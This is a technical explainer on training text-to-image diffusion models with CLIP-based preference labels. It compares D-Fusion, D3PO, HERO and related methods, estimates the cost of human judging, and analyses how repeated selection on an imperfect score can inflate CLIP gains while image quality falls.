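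The same researchers built a filter that favours pairs with large gaps and prompts that are well written and varied. They trained Stable Diffusion XL on the less than 0.5% of the collection that the filter selected, and report that human annotators preferred this model's images 17% more than those of a model trained on the full set. Because the filter also selects for prompt quality and variety, the gaps may explain only part of the improvement. The result also concerns PickScore and a fixed set of human labels, so it does not establish how large a gap in plain CLIP similarity must be to be meaningful.

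In D3PO's experiments with file sizes, training on the order alone worked almost as well as training on the scores. This may not hold for CLIP, which can put two images in the wrong order when their scores are close. File size is an exact measurement, so it gives the right order however small the gap.

A developer can preserve the size of the differences between CLIP scores by using the score as a reward. Hu and colleagues did this when they tried D-Fusion with the reinforcement-learning method of Black and colleagues. They took each image's CLIP score, subtracted the average for its prompt and divided by the standard deviation, using scores from the current round and all earlier ones. An image that scores far above the average for its prompt then gets a larger reward than one that scores just above it.

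Keeping the gaps between scores is not always an improvement. An image with an object's name written across it might score far above the others, and a method that keeps the gaps would reward it heavily. In a ranking, it wins only one pair, like any other image in the top half. Ranking gives too much weight to CLIP's smallest distinctions, but it also limits the influence of a single very wrong score.

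### Pairs that differ in more than alignment

If the prompt is "a monkey eating a sandwich", the winner might show a monkey with a sandwich on a beach, and the loser a monkey with empty hands in a forest. CLIP's label doesn't indicate which of these differences matters, so the update makes both the sandwich and the beach more likely.

Hu and colleagues call this visual inconsistency, and they blame it for DPO's limited success in improving alignment. Over a large number of pairs, accidental differences like the beach should partly cancel out, because some winners will have forests. But a prompt has only about eight pairs in each round, so much of the effect of these differences is likely to remain. The problem is probably worse in their basic set-up than in D3PO, because each image starts from its own noise, which makes the images for a prompt differ more from the outset.

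The ideal pair would be the image without a sandwich and a copy in which the monkey is eating one. Language model researchers can make such pairs by correcting a few words in an answer. An editing program could add the sandwich, but the edited image would have no denoising trajectory, which the stepwise loss needs. Hu and colleagues tried to reconstruct trajectories by running the denoising process backwards from the edited image, but this brought no noticeable improvement. D-Fusion avoids the problem by editing the image during denoising.

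The program first locates the objects in the winning image. At every denoising step, the generator computes cross-attention maps, which measure how strongly each part of the picture draws on each word of the prompt. The program averages the maps from one layer of the network to get a 16-by-16 grid for each word. It then marks the cells where the value for "monkey" is at least 0.03 and those where the value for "sandwich" is at least 0.005. The combined mask contains the cells marked for exactly one of the two words, which excludes places where the objects overlap.

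Next, the program goes back to the losing image's starting noise and random seed and runs the generator again. In each self-attention layer of the network, every part of the picture gathers information from the other parts. Numbers called keys determine which parts it draws on, and numbers called values determine what it takes from them. Inside the mask, the program replaces the new image's keys and values with those from the winning image:

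new keys = mask × winner's keys + (1 − mask) × own keys

It does the same with the values. The result should be an image with the winner's monkey and sandwich and the loser's forest. The program saves each noisy image along the way, so the fused image has a trajectory and can take the winner's place in the pair. The fusion starts only at the third of the 20 steps. Until then the two trajectories are identical, so the pair has no effect on the generator, and the generator learns nothing from it about the starting noise.

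Fusion sometimes fails, so the program checks the result by asking CLIP again. It accepts the fused image only if:

score(fused) − score(loser) ≥ threshold × ( score(winner) − score(loser) )

Hu and colleagues call this setting the adoption threshold and use a value of 1.0, so the fused image must score at least as high as the original winner. If the winner scores 0.36 and the loser 0.30, a fused image that scores 0.35 fails, and the program goes back to the original pair. At a threshold of 0.5, any score of 0.33 or higher would pass.

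CLIP's scores determine both which image wins and whether the edited copy is good enough. The second check catches failures that CLIP can detect, such as a missing sandwich. But if CLIP overrates a certain kind of image, it may do so both times, and a strict threshold favours fused images whose scores happen to be too high. A check by a different model or a person would be more independent.

For every pair, D-Fusion also has to run the winning image again to collect its maps, keys and values, and then generate the fused image. With 320 pairs, that adds 640 runs of the generator, doubling the round's total. The method also requires some human work. Hu and colleagues chose the mask thresholds for each training prompt by generating a few images and checking whether the mask outlined the right object. They say that rough values are enough, but someone still has to look at a few images for every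 new prompt. But their models reached higher CLIP scores than models trained with ordinary DPO on the same number of images.

### How long people would take

How much time CLIP saves depends on how carefully people would otherwise look at the images. The evaluators in *HERO*, by Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024), saw 64 or 128 images for one prompt at once and took about half a second to mark each as good or bad. For *Mutual Information Divergence* (2022), a paper on evaluation metrics, paid workers rated the quality and alignment of ten images at a time. The website made them spend at least 150 seconds on each set, or 15 seconds an image.

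*Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) reports that people took a median of 18 seconds to rate how real an image looked and how well it matched its caption. Annotators for *GenEval* (2023), a test of whether generators draw the right objects, took one to two minutes to answer a series of questions about each image.

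The table uses these times to estimate how long people would take to look at the images in D-Fusion's training, with one person per image. Their pay is calculated from the rates in the same papers.

| Kind of rating | Time per image | One round (640 images) | Whole run (25,600 images) | Payment for the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad, many images at once | 0.5 seconds | 5 minutes | 3.6 hours | – |
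| Quality and alignment, with a minimum time | 15 seconds | 2.7 hours | 107 hours | $540 |
| Realism and alignment | 18 seconds | 3.2 hours | 128 hours | $1,280 |
| A series of questions | 1–2 minutes | 11–21 hours | 430–850 hours | $15,400 |

At the fastest rate, one person could easily keep up with a machine that takes 45 minutes per round. But half a second is probably too short for D-Fusion's task, because the prompt changes from group to group and the rater may have to judge whether one object is to the left of another.

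Hurried ratings also tend to be less consistent. In a pilot study, Otani and colleagues compared groups of workers admitted under different requirements. The group with the loosest requirements took a median of 12 seconds, and its agreement on alignment was 0.10, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Workers with "Masters" status on Amazon's crowdsourcing site took 25 seconds and reached 0.44. The groups also differed in experience, so the extra time explains only part of the gap in agreement.

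Several people can work at once, which shortens the wait. In the main study, 148 workers gave 15,000 ratings in 30 hours. At that pace, they would rate D-Fusion's 640 images in about 77 minutes, and 40 rounds of rating and computing would take three to four days. Using human judges for a single run, at $1,280, would therefore be slow and inconvenient but feasible.

Human judging becomes much harder to justify when researchers want to compare methods. Hu and colleagues trained with and without D-Fusion on three lists of prompts, with three random seeds each, for a total of 18 runs before any additional tests. If every run used 25,600 images, judging them all would take about 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person, and cost about $23,000. People's standards may also drift over such a long period, whereas CLIP gives the same image the same score every time.

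### Keeping people in the loop

D3PO shows that online training with human judges is possible on a larger scale than D-Fusion's. To improve alignment, Yang and colleagues ran ten rounds of training. In each round, they generated two images for each of 4,000 prompts, had people choose between them, and updated the model. In total, people made 40,000 comparisons of 80,000 images, about three times as many images as in one D-Fusion run. The 16 judges made about 2,500 choices each, which would take 12 or 13 hours at 18 seconds per choice.

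Five other people then compared the models' images for 300 prompts. They preferred the D3PO model's image 55.7% of the time and the original model's 14.7% of the time. Otherwise, they chose images from models that the researchers had trained on human judgements in two simpler ways. The average CLIP similarity also rose, from 0.307 to 0.319, although the training did not use CLIP.

Yang and colleagues also used human raters to find faults that no automatic judge could reliably detect at the time. For the prompt "1 hand", raters sorted 1,000 images into deformed and normal in each of five rounds. In another experiment, they marked anime characters with the wrong number of limbs or badly proportioned bodies. To make a model safer, the team gave it suggestive prompts such as "provocative art" and labelled 1,000 images in each of ten rounds. This needed only two people, one to label and one to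 check. The share of normal hands and of safe images rose, and the share of deformed characters fell.

HERO needs far fewer labels. In each round, an evaluator marks every image as good or bad and picks the best one. A small network then learns to turn images into vectors so that the good images are close to the best one and the bad images are further away. Each image's reward is the cosine between its vector and the best image's vector. This resembles CLIP similarity, except that a chosen image replaces the prompt and one person's labels determine what counts as similar.

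HERO also generates the next batch from starting noise close to the noise that led to good images. This produces more good images early on. When Hiranaka and colleagues used fresh random noise instead, success rose much more slowly.

On the hand task, HERO produced normal hands 34.2% of the time after 1,152 labels, compared with 33.3% for D3PO after about 5,000 labels and 11.9% for the original model. On four other prompts, training with 512 labels per prompt raised success rates from 35–42% to 75–99.5%. At half a second a label, plus a few seconds per round to pick the best image, 512 labels take about five minutes.

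These success rates are less certain than they look, because the person who gave the feedback for a model also judged its results, on only 64 images per run. And for a prompt about mountains seen from a train window, having GPT-4 write a longer prompt raised the original model's success rate from 41% to 94% without any training.

Hiranaka and colleagues also tested whether it helps for the reward to reflect how good an image is, which is information that sorting discards. On a prompt about narcissus flowers, success was 78% when every good image got a reward of 1 and every bad one got 0, and 91% with graded rewards. This is only one prompt, but it suggests that a yes-or-no label leaves out useful information when labels are scarce.

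HERO's main limitation is that it trains on one prompt at a time. D-Fusion's list has 40 prompts, and 512 labels for each would come to 20,480, almost as many as the 25,600 images that CLIP scored. Some of what a model learns carries over to related prompts. When Hiranaka and colleagues trained a model on a single suggestive prompt and then gave it 14 others, 87% of the images it made were safe, compared with 57.5% for the original model. But there is little reason to expect that a model trained to draw one blue rose in a vase would get better at drawing a dog to the left of a chair.

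CLIP makes the most sense when a developer has many prompts, needs many rounds or wants to compare several training methods, and when success depends mainly on whether the right objects appear. "A lion driving a car", from D-Fusion's prompt list, is a reasonable case because the usual failure is a missing lion or car. CLIP is a doubtful choice for D-Fusion's prompts about position, such as "the person on the right of the dog". An image with the person on the wrong side still contains both objects, and CLIP's poor results on word order suggest it would often fail to give that image a lower score.

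Human judges are better than CLIP when the goal is narrow and CLIP is likely to miss the fault, as with deformed hands, or when the goal is to match one person's taste. In one of HERO's experiments, one evaluator wanted green mountains and another wanted snowy ones. Each got a model that followed their preference, which no general-purpose score could have done for both.

Training on general preferences can work against what a particular prompt asks for. When Hiranaka and colleagues used PickScore as the judge for the train-window prompt, the success rate fell from 41% to 37.5%, while HERO reached 99.5%. They suggest that people usually prefer a landscape without a window in the way. PickScore did raise the success rate on the other three prompts. On the blue rose, it went from 35% to 71% in 50 rounds, while HERO reached 81% in eight.

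The hardest case is a large and varied set of prompts whose images have faults that CLIP cannot detect, such as objects in the wrong positions or the wrong number of objects. HERO would need new labels for most of the prompts, and CLIP's labels would be unreliable. D3PO's sixteen evaluators show that people can do this work, but a developer has to pay for it again with every new training run.

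## What the experiments found, and how to read a gain in CLIP score

In all the experiments described here, training on CLIP's labels raised CLIP scores. It is harder to establish whether the images improved, because researchers often also measure the result with CLIP or a scorer derived from it.

### Relabelling a fixed set of pairs

The simplest test involves no online training. Wallace and colleagues had an automatic judge, instead of a person, pick the winner in each pair of generated images. They used four judges: CLIP, HPS v2, PickScore and an aesthetic predictor that ignores the prompt. They trained a separate copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on each judge's labels, using the same settings and 1,000 updates of 2,048 pairs each.

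They then compared each tuned copy with the original model. Both models made images for the same prompts, and the tuned model won whenever its image got the higher score. All four judges also served as scorers, so the results form a grid of 16 win rates, with a row for each training judge and a column for each scorer. A win rate of 50% means no overall change by that scorer's measure.

Training on labels from CLIP mainly improved alignment, as measured by CLIP itself. Labels from the aesthetic predictor raised aesthetic scores but lowered CLIP scores, while labels from HPS v2 and PickScore raised both. Wallace and colleagues consider the CLIP result an advance because earlier methods that trained a generator directly on a score had improved simple visual appeal but not alignment.

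In four of the 16 cells, the same model supplied the labels and scored the results, so a high win rate there mostly confirms that the training worked. The other cells are more informative. For example, CLIP scores dropped under aesthetic labels, so a developer who trains for one quality can lose another that the labels ignore. But automatic scorers produced all 16 numbers, so the results don't establish that people would find the CLIP-trained model's images a better match.

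Wallace and colleagues had people judge a model trained on PickScore's labels for 2,000 updates. They used the 1,632 prompts in PartiPrompts, and the majority of five raters decided each comparison. The model won 63.3% of comparisons for general preference, compared with 59.8% for a model trained on the original human labels. If each prompt was compared once, two equally good models would show a gap this large by chance about 4% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

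PickScore's labels can train a generator better than the human labels PickScore was meant to imitate, even though it matches people's choices on only 64.2% of Pick-a-Pic's validation pairs. At that rate, relabelling probably changed about a third of the labels. Wallace and colleagues describe this as a form of data cleaning. It replaces one user's hasty or unusual choice with an estimate of what users in general would choose. A judge can therefore disagree with many recorded choices and still provide a better training signal than they do. The same could be true of CLIP, which disagrees with about 43% of the choices. But PickScore learned from human preferences and plain CLIP did not, so there is less reason to think that CLIP's disagreements are corrections.

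### What D-Fusion achieved

To test D-Fusion, Hu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 online on three lists of 40 prompts. After each round, they generated images from every model with the same random seeds and averaged the CLIP similarity. D-Fusion scored higher than ordinary DPO at almost every point in training, and adding it to two reinforcement-learning methods also raised their scores.

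Twenty-two people also looked at sets of three images, one each from the original model, the DPO model and the D-Fusion model, and picked the one that best matched the prompt. On all three lists, they picked the D-Fusion image most often.

The last test used 40 new prompts for each list and 1,280 images per model. The figures are plain cosines.

| Kind of prompt | Original model | Ordinary DPO | DPO with D-Fusion | Gain from DPO | Gain with D-Fusion |
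|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal doing something | 0.3725 | 0.3733 | 0.3758 | 0.0008 | 0.0033 |
| Object with a colour and material | 0.3396 | 0.3407 | 0.3446 | 0.0011 | 0.0050 |
| Two objects in a stated position | 0.3213 | 0.3230 | 0.3276 | 0.0017 | 0.0063 |

The gains with D-Fusion are about four times those from ordinary DPO, but all the gains are small. Scores cannot be compared across rows, because CLIP's typical score depends on the wording of the text. The higher scores in the first row therefore do not mean that the generator draws actions better than positions.

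The new prompts also resemble the old ones. In the animal list, 20 of the 40 are new pairings of a familiar animal with a familiar activity. For example, the generator had trained on "a cat driving a car" and "a dog playing basketball", and was tested on "a cat playing basketball". Ten other prompts introduced a new animal, and the last ten a new activity, such as riding a bike. We can't tell from an average over all 40 whether the gain extended to the new activities, which would be a more impressive result.

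### B²-DiffuRL and the loss of variety

The same group had already used CLIP as a reward in *Towards Better Alignment* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which starts from DDPO, the reinforcement-learning method of Black and colleagues. DDPO gives every denoising step the same reward, although some steps contribute more than others to the match between image and prompt.

B²-DiffuRL changes the training in two ways. It first trains only the last 14 of the 20 steps, then gradually extends the training back to the beginning. It also makes three images from the same partly noisy image and compares the best with the worst. These images share their early steps, so they tend to have a similar layout and style, and any difference in score must come from the later steps.

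An experiment with 256 such groups of three supports the idea that equal rewards are misleading. When the images separated at the very start, 66.4% of the groups contained both a well-aligned and a poorly aligned image. When they separated with ten steps to go, 28.9% still did. So for many images, the first half of the trajectory had not determined whether the result would match the prompt.

The group trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 25,600 CLIP scores, the same number as in a D-Fusion run. The table gives the average CLIP similarity on new prompts, again as plain cosines, and the inception score, which measures variety.

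| Kind of prompt | CLIP: original | CLIP: DDPO | CLIP: B²-DiffuRL | Variety: original | Variety: DDPO | Variety: B²-DiffuRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal doing something | 0.3515 | 0.3698 | 0.3748 | 1.318 | 1.289 | 1.313 |
| Coloured fruit or vegetable | 0.3168 | 0.3175 | 0.3252 | 1.413 | 1.332 | 1.358 |
| Two objects in a stated position | 0.2977 | 0.3134 | 0.3183 | 1.358 | 1.327 | 1.335 |

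B²-DiffuRL's gains in CLIP score are larger than D-Fusion's, reaching 0.023 for animals. This doesn't show that B²-DiffuRL is the better method, because it was tested on an older generator with more room to improve and on different prompts. About 80 raters compared images from the original model, DDPO and B²-DiffuRL, and most often chose B²-DiffuRL's as the best match for all three kinds of prompt.

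Both methods reduced variety, and the loss was easy to see in DDPO's images. For the animal prompts, the images all had a cartoon style, though the prompts never asked for one. Hu and colleagues suggest that pictures of something like a bear washing dishes are mostly cartoons in the generator's original training data, so cartoon versions tend to get higher CLIP scores. For the other two kinds of prompt, the backgrounds tended to become a single colour.

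The inception score registers this change only weakly. Its formula is:

inception score = exp( average over images of KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y) ) )

Here p(y | x) gives a classifier's probabilities for what image x shows, and p(y) is the average of those probabilities over all the images. The score is 1 if the classifier gives every image the same probabilities, and it rises as the images fall into more distinct classes. For coloured fruit and vegetables, the amount by which the score exceeded 1 fell by about a fifth with DDPO and by about an eighth with B²-DiffuRL.

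The inception score can stay high when a generator makes the same picture every time for a given prompt, because a fox on a bike and a whale on a bike still fall into different classes. It may also not reflect a change from photographs to cartoons if the animals stay recognisable. The original inception score uses an image classifier unrelated to CLIP, but B²-DiffuRL's version uses CLIP's image network, so its measure of variety also depends on CLIP.

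### How much is a gain of 0.003?

The B²-DiffuRL researchers made 768 pairs of images that differed only in the last of their 20 denoising steps. They could not tell the two images in a pair apart by eye, and in nearly all the pairs the CLIP similarities differed by less than 0.01. A gain smaller than 0.01 for a single image may therefore not be visible to a person.

Random variations in score largely cancel out in an average over many images. Suppose that adding a missing sandwich raises an image's score by 0.05. D-Fusion's average gain of 0.0033 on the animal prompts could then mean that one image in 15 gained its sandwich while the rest stayed the same. Ordinary DPO's gain of 0.0008 would correspond to about one in 60. The same averages could also come from a slight change in colour or style that raised every image's score a little without fixing anything. To tell these cases apart, a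 researcher needs the whole distribution of scores or a count of the images that contain a sandwich.

By a rough estimate, D-Fusion's gains in CLIP score are probably real, but those from ordinary DPO could be mostly noise. If we guess that scores vary between images with a standard deviation of about 0.03, the difference between two averages of 1,280 images has a standard error of about 0.001. Using the same seeds for both models should reduce this error, but differences between training runs add uncertainty that the estimate leaves out.

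Hu and colleagues also used the lookalike pairs to choose between CLIP and another judge, in which the vision-language model LLaVA describes the image and a language model compares the description with the prompt. This judge's scores often differed by more than 0.01 between lookalikes, while training raised them by only 0.01 to 0.03. They therefore recommend CLIP as the reward.

That is a good argument that CLIP is steadier, but its scores could be steady and still wrong. A scorer that gave every image 0.3 would pass the lookalike test. The test also doesn't measure how well either judge detects a missing object, which is what the reward is for. CLIP does have a clear practical advantage, since training took about 36 hours with it and about 80 with the description-based judge.

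### Does the online part help?

Comparing the results of D-Fusion and B²-DiffuRL, which trained online, with those of Wallace and colleagues, who used fixed pairs, can't show what online training adds, because the experiments differ in too many other ways. A fair test would use the same starting generator, judge and number of pairs, and change only whether the pairs came from the current model.

Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL with an online method, Diff.-NPO, and report that it consistently outperformed existing preference-based methods. But Diff.-NPO also uses a different loss, which measures each update against both the original model and the generator from the previous step, so we can't credit its advantage to the fresh pairs alone.

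According to *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025), offline methods may be competitive when a large, high-quality collection of preferences already exists, while online methods are more suitable when preferences are scarce and the generator can explore. D-Fusion's prompts fit the online case, since no large collection of human choices exists for whales driving cars. But when CLIP scores the images, exploring also lets the generator find ones that CLIP overrates, which a fixed set of pairs may not contain.

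### One CLIP model in three roles

In the D-Fusion experiments, the same CLIP model ranks the images, decides which fused images to accept and measures the final result. A change in its average score has two parts:

change in CLIP score = change in alignment + change in CLIP's error

An image can win a CLIP comparison by matching the prompt better or by having a feature that CLIP overrates, so training on CLIP's choices increases both. A gain in CLIP score doesn't show how much came from each. If DDPO's cartoons scored higher partly because CLIP associates such prompts with cartoons, then some of DDPO's gain came from CLIP overrating the cartoon style.

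Testing on new prompts shows whether what the generator has learned carries over, but it does not solve the problem, because CLIP still scores the images and makes the same errors. A generator that has learned to draw animals driving cars as cartoons will probably do so for an animal it has not trained on, and the same bias in CLIP will raise the new image's score.

The circularity also affects the comparison between D-Fusion and ordinary DPO. Because CLIP checks the fused images too, D-Fusion's winners have CLIP scores at least as high as the winners DPO would have used for the same images. Part of D-Fusion's advantage may come from this extra round of selection by CLIP rather than from pairs that differ in fewer irrelevant ways. Training D-Fusion without the check would help separate the two explanations.

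The test with 22 raters is the best evidence that D-Fusion did more than exploit CLIP's errors. The raters had no part in the training, and they judged directly what the CLIP score was meant to estimate. If the gain in score had come entirely from CLIP's errors, they would have had little reason to prefer D-Fusion's images.

But the raters judged only which image best matched its prompt. A cartoon of a lion in a car on a blank background can win against a detailed photograph of a lion beside a car. The raters also saw only one image from each model, so they couldn't tell that the trained model makes nearly the same picture from every seed. Choosing among three images only ranks the models relative to each other, so a model could win most comparisons even if most of its images lack an object the prompt asked for, as long as the other models do worse.

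CLIP similarity is a more convincing measure when it played no part in the training. In D3PO's experiment with human judges, for example, the rise in CLIP score cannot come from selection by CLIP, so it is decent evidence that people's choices improved alignment.

### When the generator and the judge share a text network

A generator uses a text network to turn the prompt into vectors that guide the denoising. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 use the text half of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 CLIP. Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses the text half of a ViT-H/14 model from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. Hu and colleagues used a ViT-H/14 model as D-Fusion's judge and cite OpenCLIP for it, so the judge and Stable Diffusion 2.1 very probably share a text network.

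The judge and the generator could therefore have trouble distinguishing some of the same prompts. If the network produces almost the same vector for "the person on the right of the dog" and "the dog on the right of the person", the judge cannot reliably reward the correct arrangement. The generator may also have trouble with this distinction. But it receives a separate vector for each token, while the judge uses one vector for the whole prompt, so the generator may still have information about word order that the judge lacks.

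Training on CLIP's judgements can raise the CLIP score even when the judge and the generator have different text networks. It did so in B²-DiffuRL, which used a ViT-H/14 judge with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and for Wallace and colleagues, who used a ViT-H/14 judge with version 1.5.

In *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 500 images that HPS v2 rated highly. PickScore, aesthetic and ImageReward scores improved, but CLIP scores fell. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has the same text network as the CLIP model that scores the images, and the researchers argue that CLIP scores fell because the generator drifted away from what that network originally learned.

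The explanation is possible, but their other results make it less persuasive. CLIP scores rose when they increased the number of selected images, and they attributed this to the shared network as well. An explanation that accounts for both a fall and a rise does not help much in predicting the next result. Scoring the same images with a CLIP model that has a different text network would test it directly. If sharing is the cause, the fall should shrink or disappear.

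### Scorers that descend from CLIP

One remedy for circular evaluation is to use held-out scores, as Wu and colleagues did when testing their method, Diffusion-DRO. The method learns from the selected images while pushing the generator away from its own current output. They selected the images with HPS v2, so they left it out of the main evaluation and used PickScore, CLIP, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor.

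Leaving out the scorer used for selection is good practice, but the remaining scorers may be closely related to it. HPS v2 and PickScore are both built from CLIP, and the LAION aesthetic predictor, often used to rate attractiveness, is a small network that takes CLIP's image vector as input. If CLIP's image network mistakes lettering for an object, or loses a small detail when it shrinks the picture, all three may have the same problem. A generator that exploits the error could raise its training score and its held-out scores together.

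Scorers with a common origin can still disagree, as Diffusion-DRO's results on the HPD v2 prompts show. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each scorer rated Diffusion-DRO's images above those from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, or in which people in a user study preferred them.

| Judge of the result | Diffusion-DRO preferred |
|---|---|
| PickScore | 90.5 |
| ImageReward | 87.7 |
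| Aesthetic predictor | 82.9 |
| CLIP | 46.6 |
| People | 75 |

Although PickScore was built from CLIP, its results here differ sharply from CLIP's. They are much closer to those of ImageReward, which is built on BLIP, a different image-and-text model. Training on human preferences seems to have changed PickScore a great deal, so its agreement with plain CLIP would be some evidence that a gain in CLIP score is real, though weaker evidence than agreement from a model with no CLIP in it.

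The CLIP result also shows that a flat CLIP score does not necessarily mean a lack of progress. People preferred the new images three times out of four, although CLIP scores slightly favoured the old ones. The new images may have been more attractive without matching their prompts any better. If so, the CLIP scores measured alignment correctly, and people preferred the new images because they were judging more than alignment.

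The average of the four automatic scorers was closer to people's choices than most of the individual scores were. Against the original model, the average was 76.9%. Wu and colleagues also compared Diffusion-DRO with two stronger models, and the averages were 59.6% and 63.8%, compared with 56.7% and 66.7% for people. All three averages were within three points of the human result. Three comparisons are too few to establish a rule, and the agreement could easily fail for a generator trained on one of the four scorers.

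### An evaluation that could detect the problem

A convincing test of CLIP as a judge would ask people to compare two images without knowing which model made which. The images should come from the same prompt and appear in random order, and people should be able to choose a tie. The test should ask separately about overall preference, visual appeal regardless of the prompt, and alignment with the prompt, as Wallace and colleagues did. *SAIL* (2026), which trains generators with very little human feedback, points out that a single reward model often fails to capture qualities such as composition, realism and aesthetic appeal. Asking only about alignment would miss the qualities most likely to suffer when a generator is trained on CLIP score.

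Smaller improvements take more comparisons to detect. If the true preference for the new model is 60%, about 190 comparisons give an 80% chance of distinguishing the result from an even split at the usual 5% significance threshold. If it is 55%, about 780 are needed. At 18 seconds per image and two images per comparison, one person could make 780 comparisons in about eight hours. A developer can therefore probably afford human judges for the evaluation, even if having them judge 25,600 training images would be too expensive.

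People should also judge, yes or no, whether each image shows what the prompt asks for. This gives a success rate, and a rise from 20% to 35% is much easier to interpret than a rise of 0.003 in cosine similarity.

Automatic object checks can extend that question to thousands of images. For "the person on the right of the dog", an object detector can find the person and the dog, and a program can compare their positions, which tests the spatial relation that CLIP handles poorly. For "a lion driving a car", the detector can confirm that both are present but not that the lion is driving. GenEval, the object test mentioned earlier, uses CLIP to classify colours. For prompts about colours, or materials such as marble or wool, a vision-language model that answers questions about the image would be a more independent check, provided it does not use CLIP's image network itself.

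Variety has to be measured within each prompt. A researcher could use each model to make 50 images of "a fox riding a bike" from different seeds, then measure how far apart the images are on average. DINO, an image network trained on pictures without captions, would be a more independent measure than CLIP. Some loss of variety is acceptable, because if the original model often left out the bike, a model that always includes it will produce more similar images. It therefore also helps to have people look at each set of 50 images and note whether the style and background still vary.

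Finally, the researcher should repeat the training with several seeds and run these tests at several points during training. A model's images may look good after 10 rounds and worse after 40, even though its CLIP score has risen the whole time.

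## Why repeated selection on an imperfect score can go wrong

A generator's images can get worse while its CLIP score rises, even when the training code works correctly. This comes from repeatedly selecting the generator's images with an imperfect score and training it on the selected images.

### Selection favours error

Suppose each image's score equals its quality (how much a person would like it as an answer to its prompt) plus a random error. The highest-scoring image out of 16 probably has above-average quality, but its score probably also overstates that quality, because a positive error makes an image more likely to come first.

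Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this effect. If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, then for images with a given score:

expected quality − average quality = (score − average score) × var(quality) / ( var(quality) + var(error) )

Here var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If quality and error have equal variance, half of any gain in score comes from quality and half from error.

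Nobody can observe these variances for CLIP, but they can be estimated from how often CLIP and people choose the same image. Assume that CLIP's score and a person's preference follow a bivariate normal distribution, in which each is bell-shaped and the two are related by a straight line with scatter around it. Then for two random images from the same prompt:

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(correlation) / π

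CLIP's agreement with human judges is 57.1%, which implies a correlation of about 0.22 between its score and human preference. An image that scores one standard deviation above average on CLIP is therefore expected to be only about 0.22 standard deviations above average in human preference. PickScore's 64.2% agreement implies a correlation of about 0.43.

The image with the highest CLIP score in a group of 16 is typically 1.77 standard deviations above the average CLIP score. By this model, it is only 0.39 standard deviations above the average in preference. If a person chose their favourite from the same 16, that image would typically be 1.77 standard deviations above the average in preference.

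The fraction in the formula is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.22 gives about 0.05. If the CLIP scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.03, a gain of one standard deviation contains about 0.0015 of quality and 0.0285 of error.

These figures probably understate CLIP's accuracy. The 57.1% is agreement with a single person, and people also disagree with one another. On the ImageReward pairs, where CLIP had the same 57.1%, two people agreed 65.3% of the time. If each person's preference combines a shared part with equally variable personal taste, and CLIP is unrelated to the personal part, its correlation with the shared part is about 0.33. This statistical model also treats differences of taste as error. CLIP's correlation with alignment alone could be well above 0.33 for prompts about objects and close to zero for prompts about positions.

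A more serious limitation is that the model can't explain why images would get worse. The fraction in the formula is always positive, so a higher score always means higher expected quality, even if the gain is smaller than hoped. Gao and colleagues also conclude that if random error of this kind were the only problem, the true score would never fall as the proxy rose. For the true score to fall, the errors must be related to quality or behave differently among extreme images, which repeated training can make common.

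### How a small advantage compounds

Call the original generator p_0. The ideal result of one round of training with a KL penalty has the form given earlier:

p_1(x) = p_0(x) × exp(r(x) / β) / Z_1

Now let p_1 be the reference model for the second round. Training multiplies the probabilities by the same factor again, so the exponents add up. After k rounds:

p_k(x) = p_0(x) × exp(k r(x) / β) / Z_k

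Z_k again makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result after k rounds with a moving reference is the same as one round with a penalty of β / k, so forty rounds are equivalent to one round with a penalty one-fortieth as strong.

Suppose that 1% of a generator's images exploit an error in CLIP, perhaps by showing the word "sandwich" on a sign, and score 0.02 higher than the rest. If β is 0.01 and each round uses the previous round's generator as the reference, each round multiplies the odds of such an image by exp(2), or about 7.4. The share of these images rises to 7% after one round, 36% after two and 80% after three. If the developer instead keeps the original generator as the reference, every round has the same ideal result, and the share stays at 7% however long training lasts.

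Genuine improvements compound in the same way, which can hide the problem at first. The next example also uses invented numbers and keeps β at 0.01. Images with no sandwich score 0.30, those with a real sandwich score 0.32, and those with only the word "sandwich" score 0.33.

| Round | No sandwich | Real sandwich | Only the word | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 79% | 20% | 1% | 0.304 |
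| 1 | 32% | 60% | 8% | 0.314 |
| 2 | 5% | 69% | 26% | 0.322 |
| 3 | under 1% | 50% | 50% | 0.325 |
| 4 | under 1% | 27% | 73% | 0.327 |
| 5 | under 1% | 12% | 88% | 0.329 |

The average score rises in every round, but the share of images with a real sandwich peaks in the second round and ends lower than it started. CLIP correctly ranks a real sandwich above no sandwich throughout, and this is the most common comparison at the start. Its one mistake becomes important only when most comparisons among the remaining images involve it.

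Keeping the original reference would hold the generator at the first row after the start, with 60% real sandwiches. That would be much better than 12%, but it would give up the improvement to 69%.

D-Fusion renews its reference every round, so the compounding applies to it in principle. Its stated objective is the average alignment score, with no KL term for distance from the original model. But the speed in these examples is not a forecast, because they assume that each round reaches its ideal result. D-Fusion makes only two passes through a few hundred pairs, which probably moves the generator a small part of the way. A neural network also can't change the probability of one kind of image without affecting similar ones.

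### Certain labels and unlimited rewards

The examples also assume that the judge chooses randomly, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, if CLIP's cosine is the reward, an image that scores 0.02 higher should win only sigmoid(0.02), or 50.5%, of its comparisons. But when a program sorts images by CLIP score, the higher-scoring image wins every time.

DPO is trained only on the choices, so it fits a reward gap that would account for them. No finite gap gives a win rate of 100%, because the sigmoid approaches 1 without reaching it. The loss for a single pair therefore keeps falling as the implied reward gap widens, from 0.13 at a gap of 2 to 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10.

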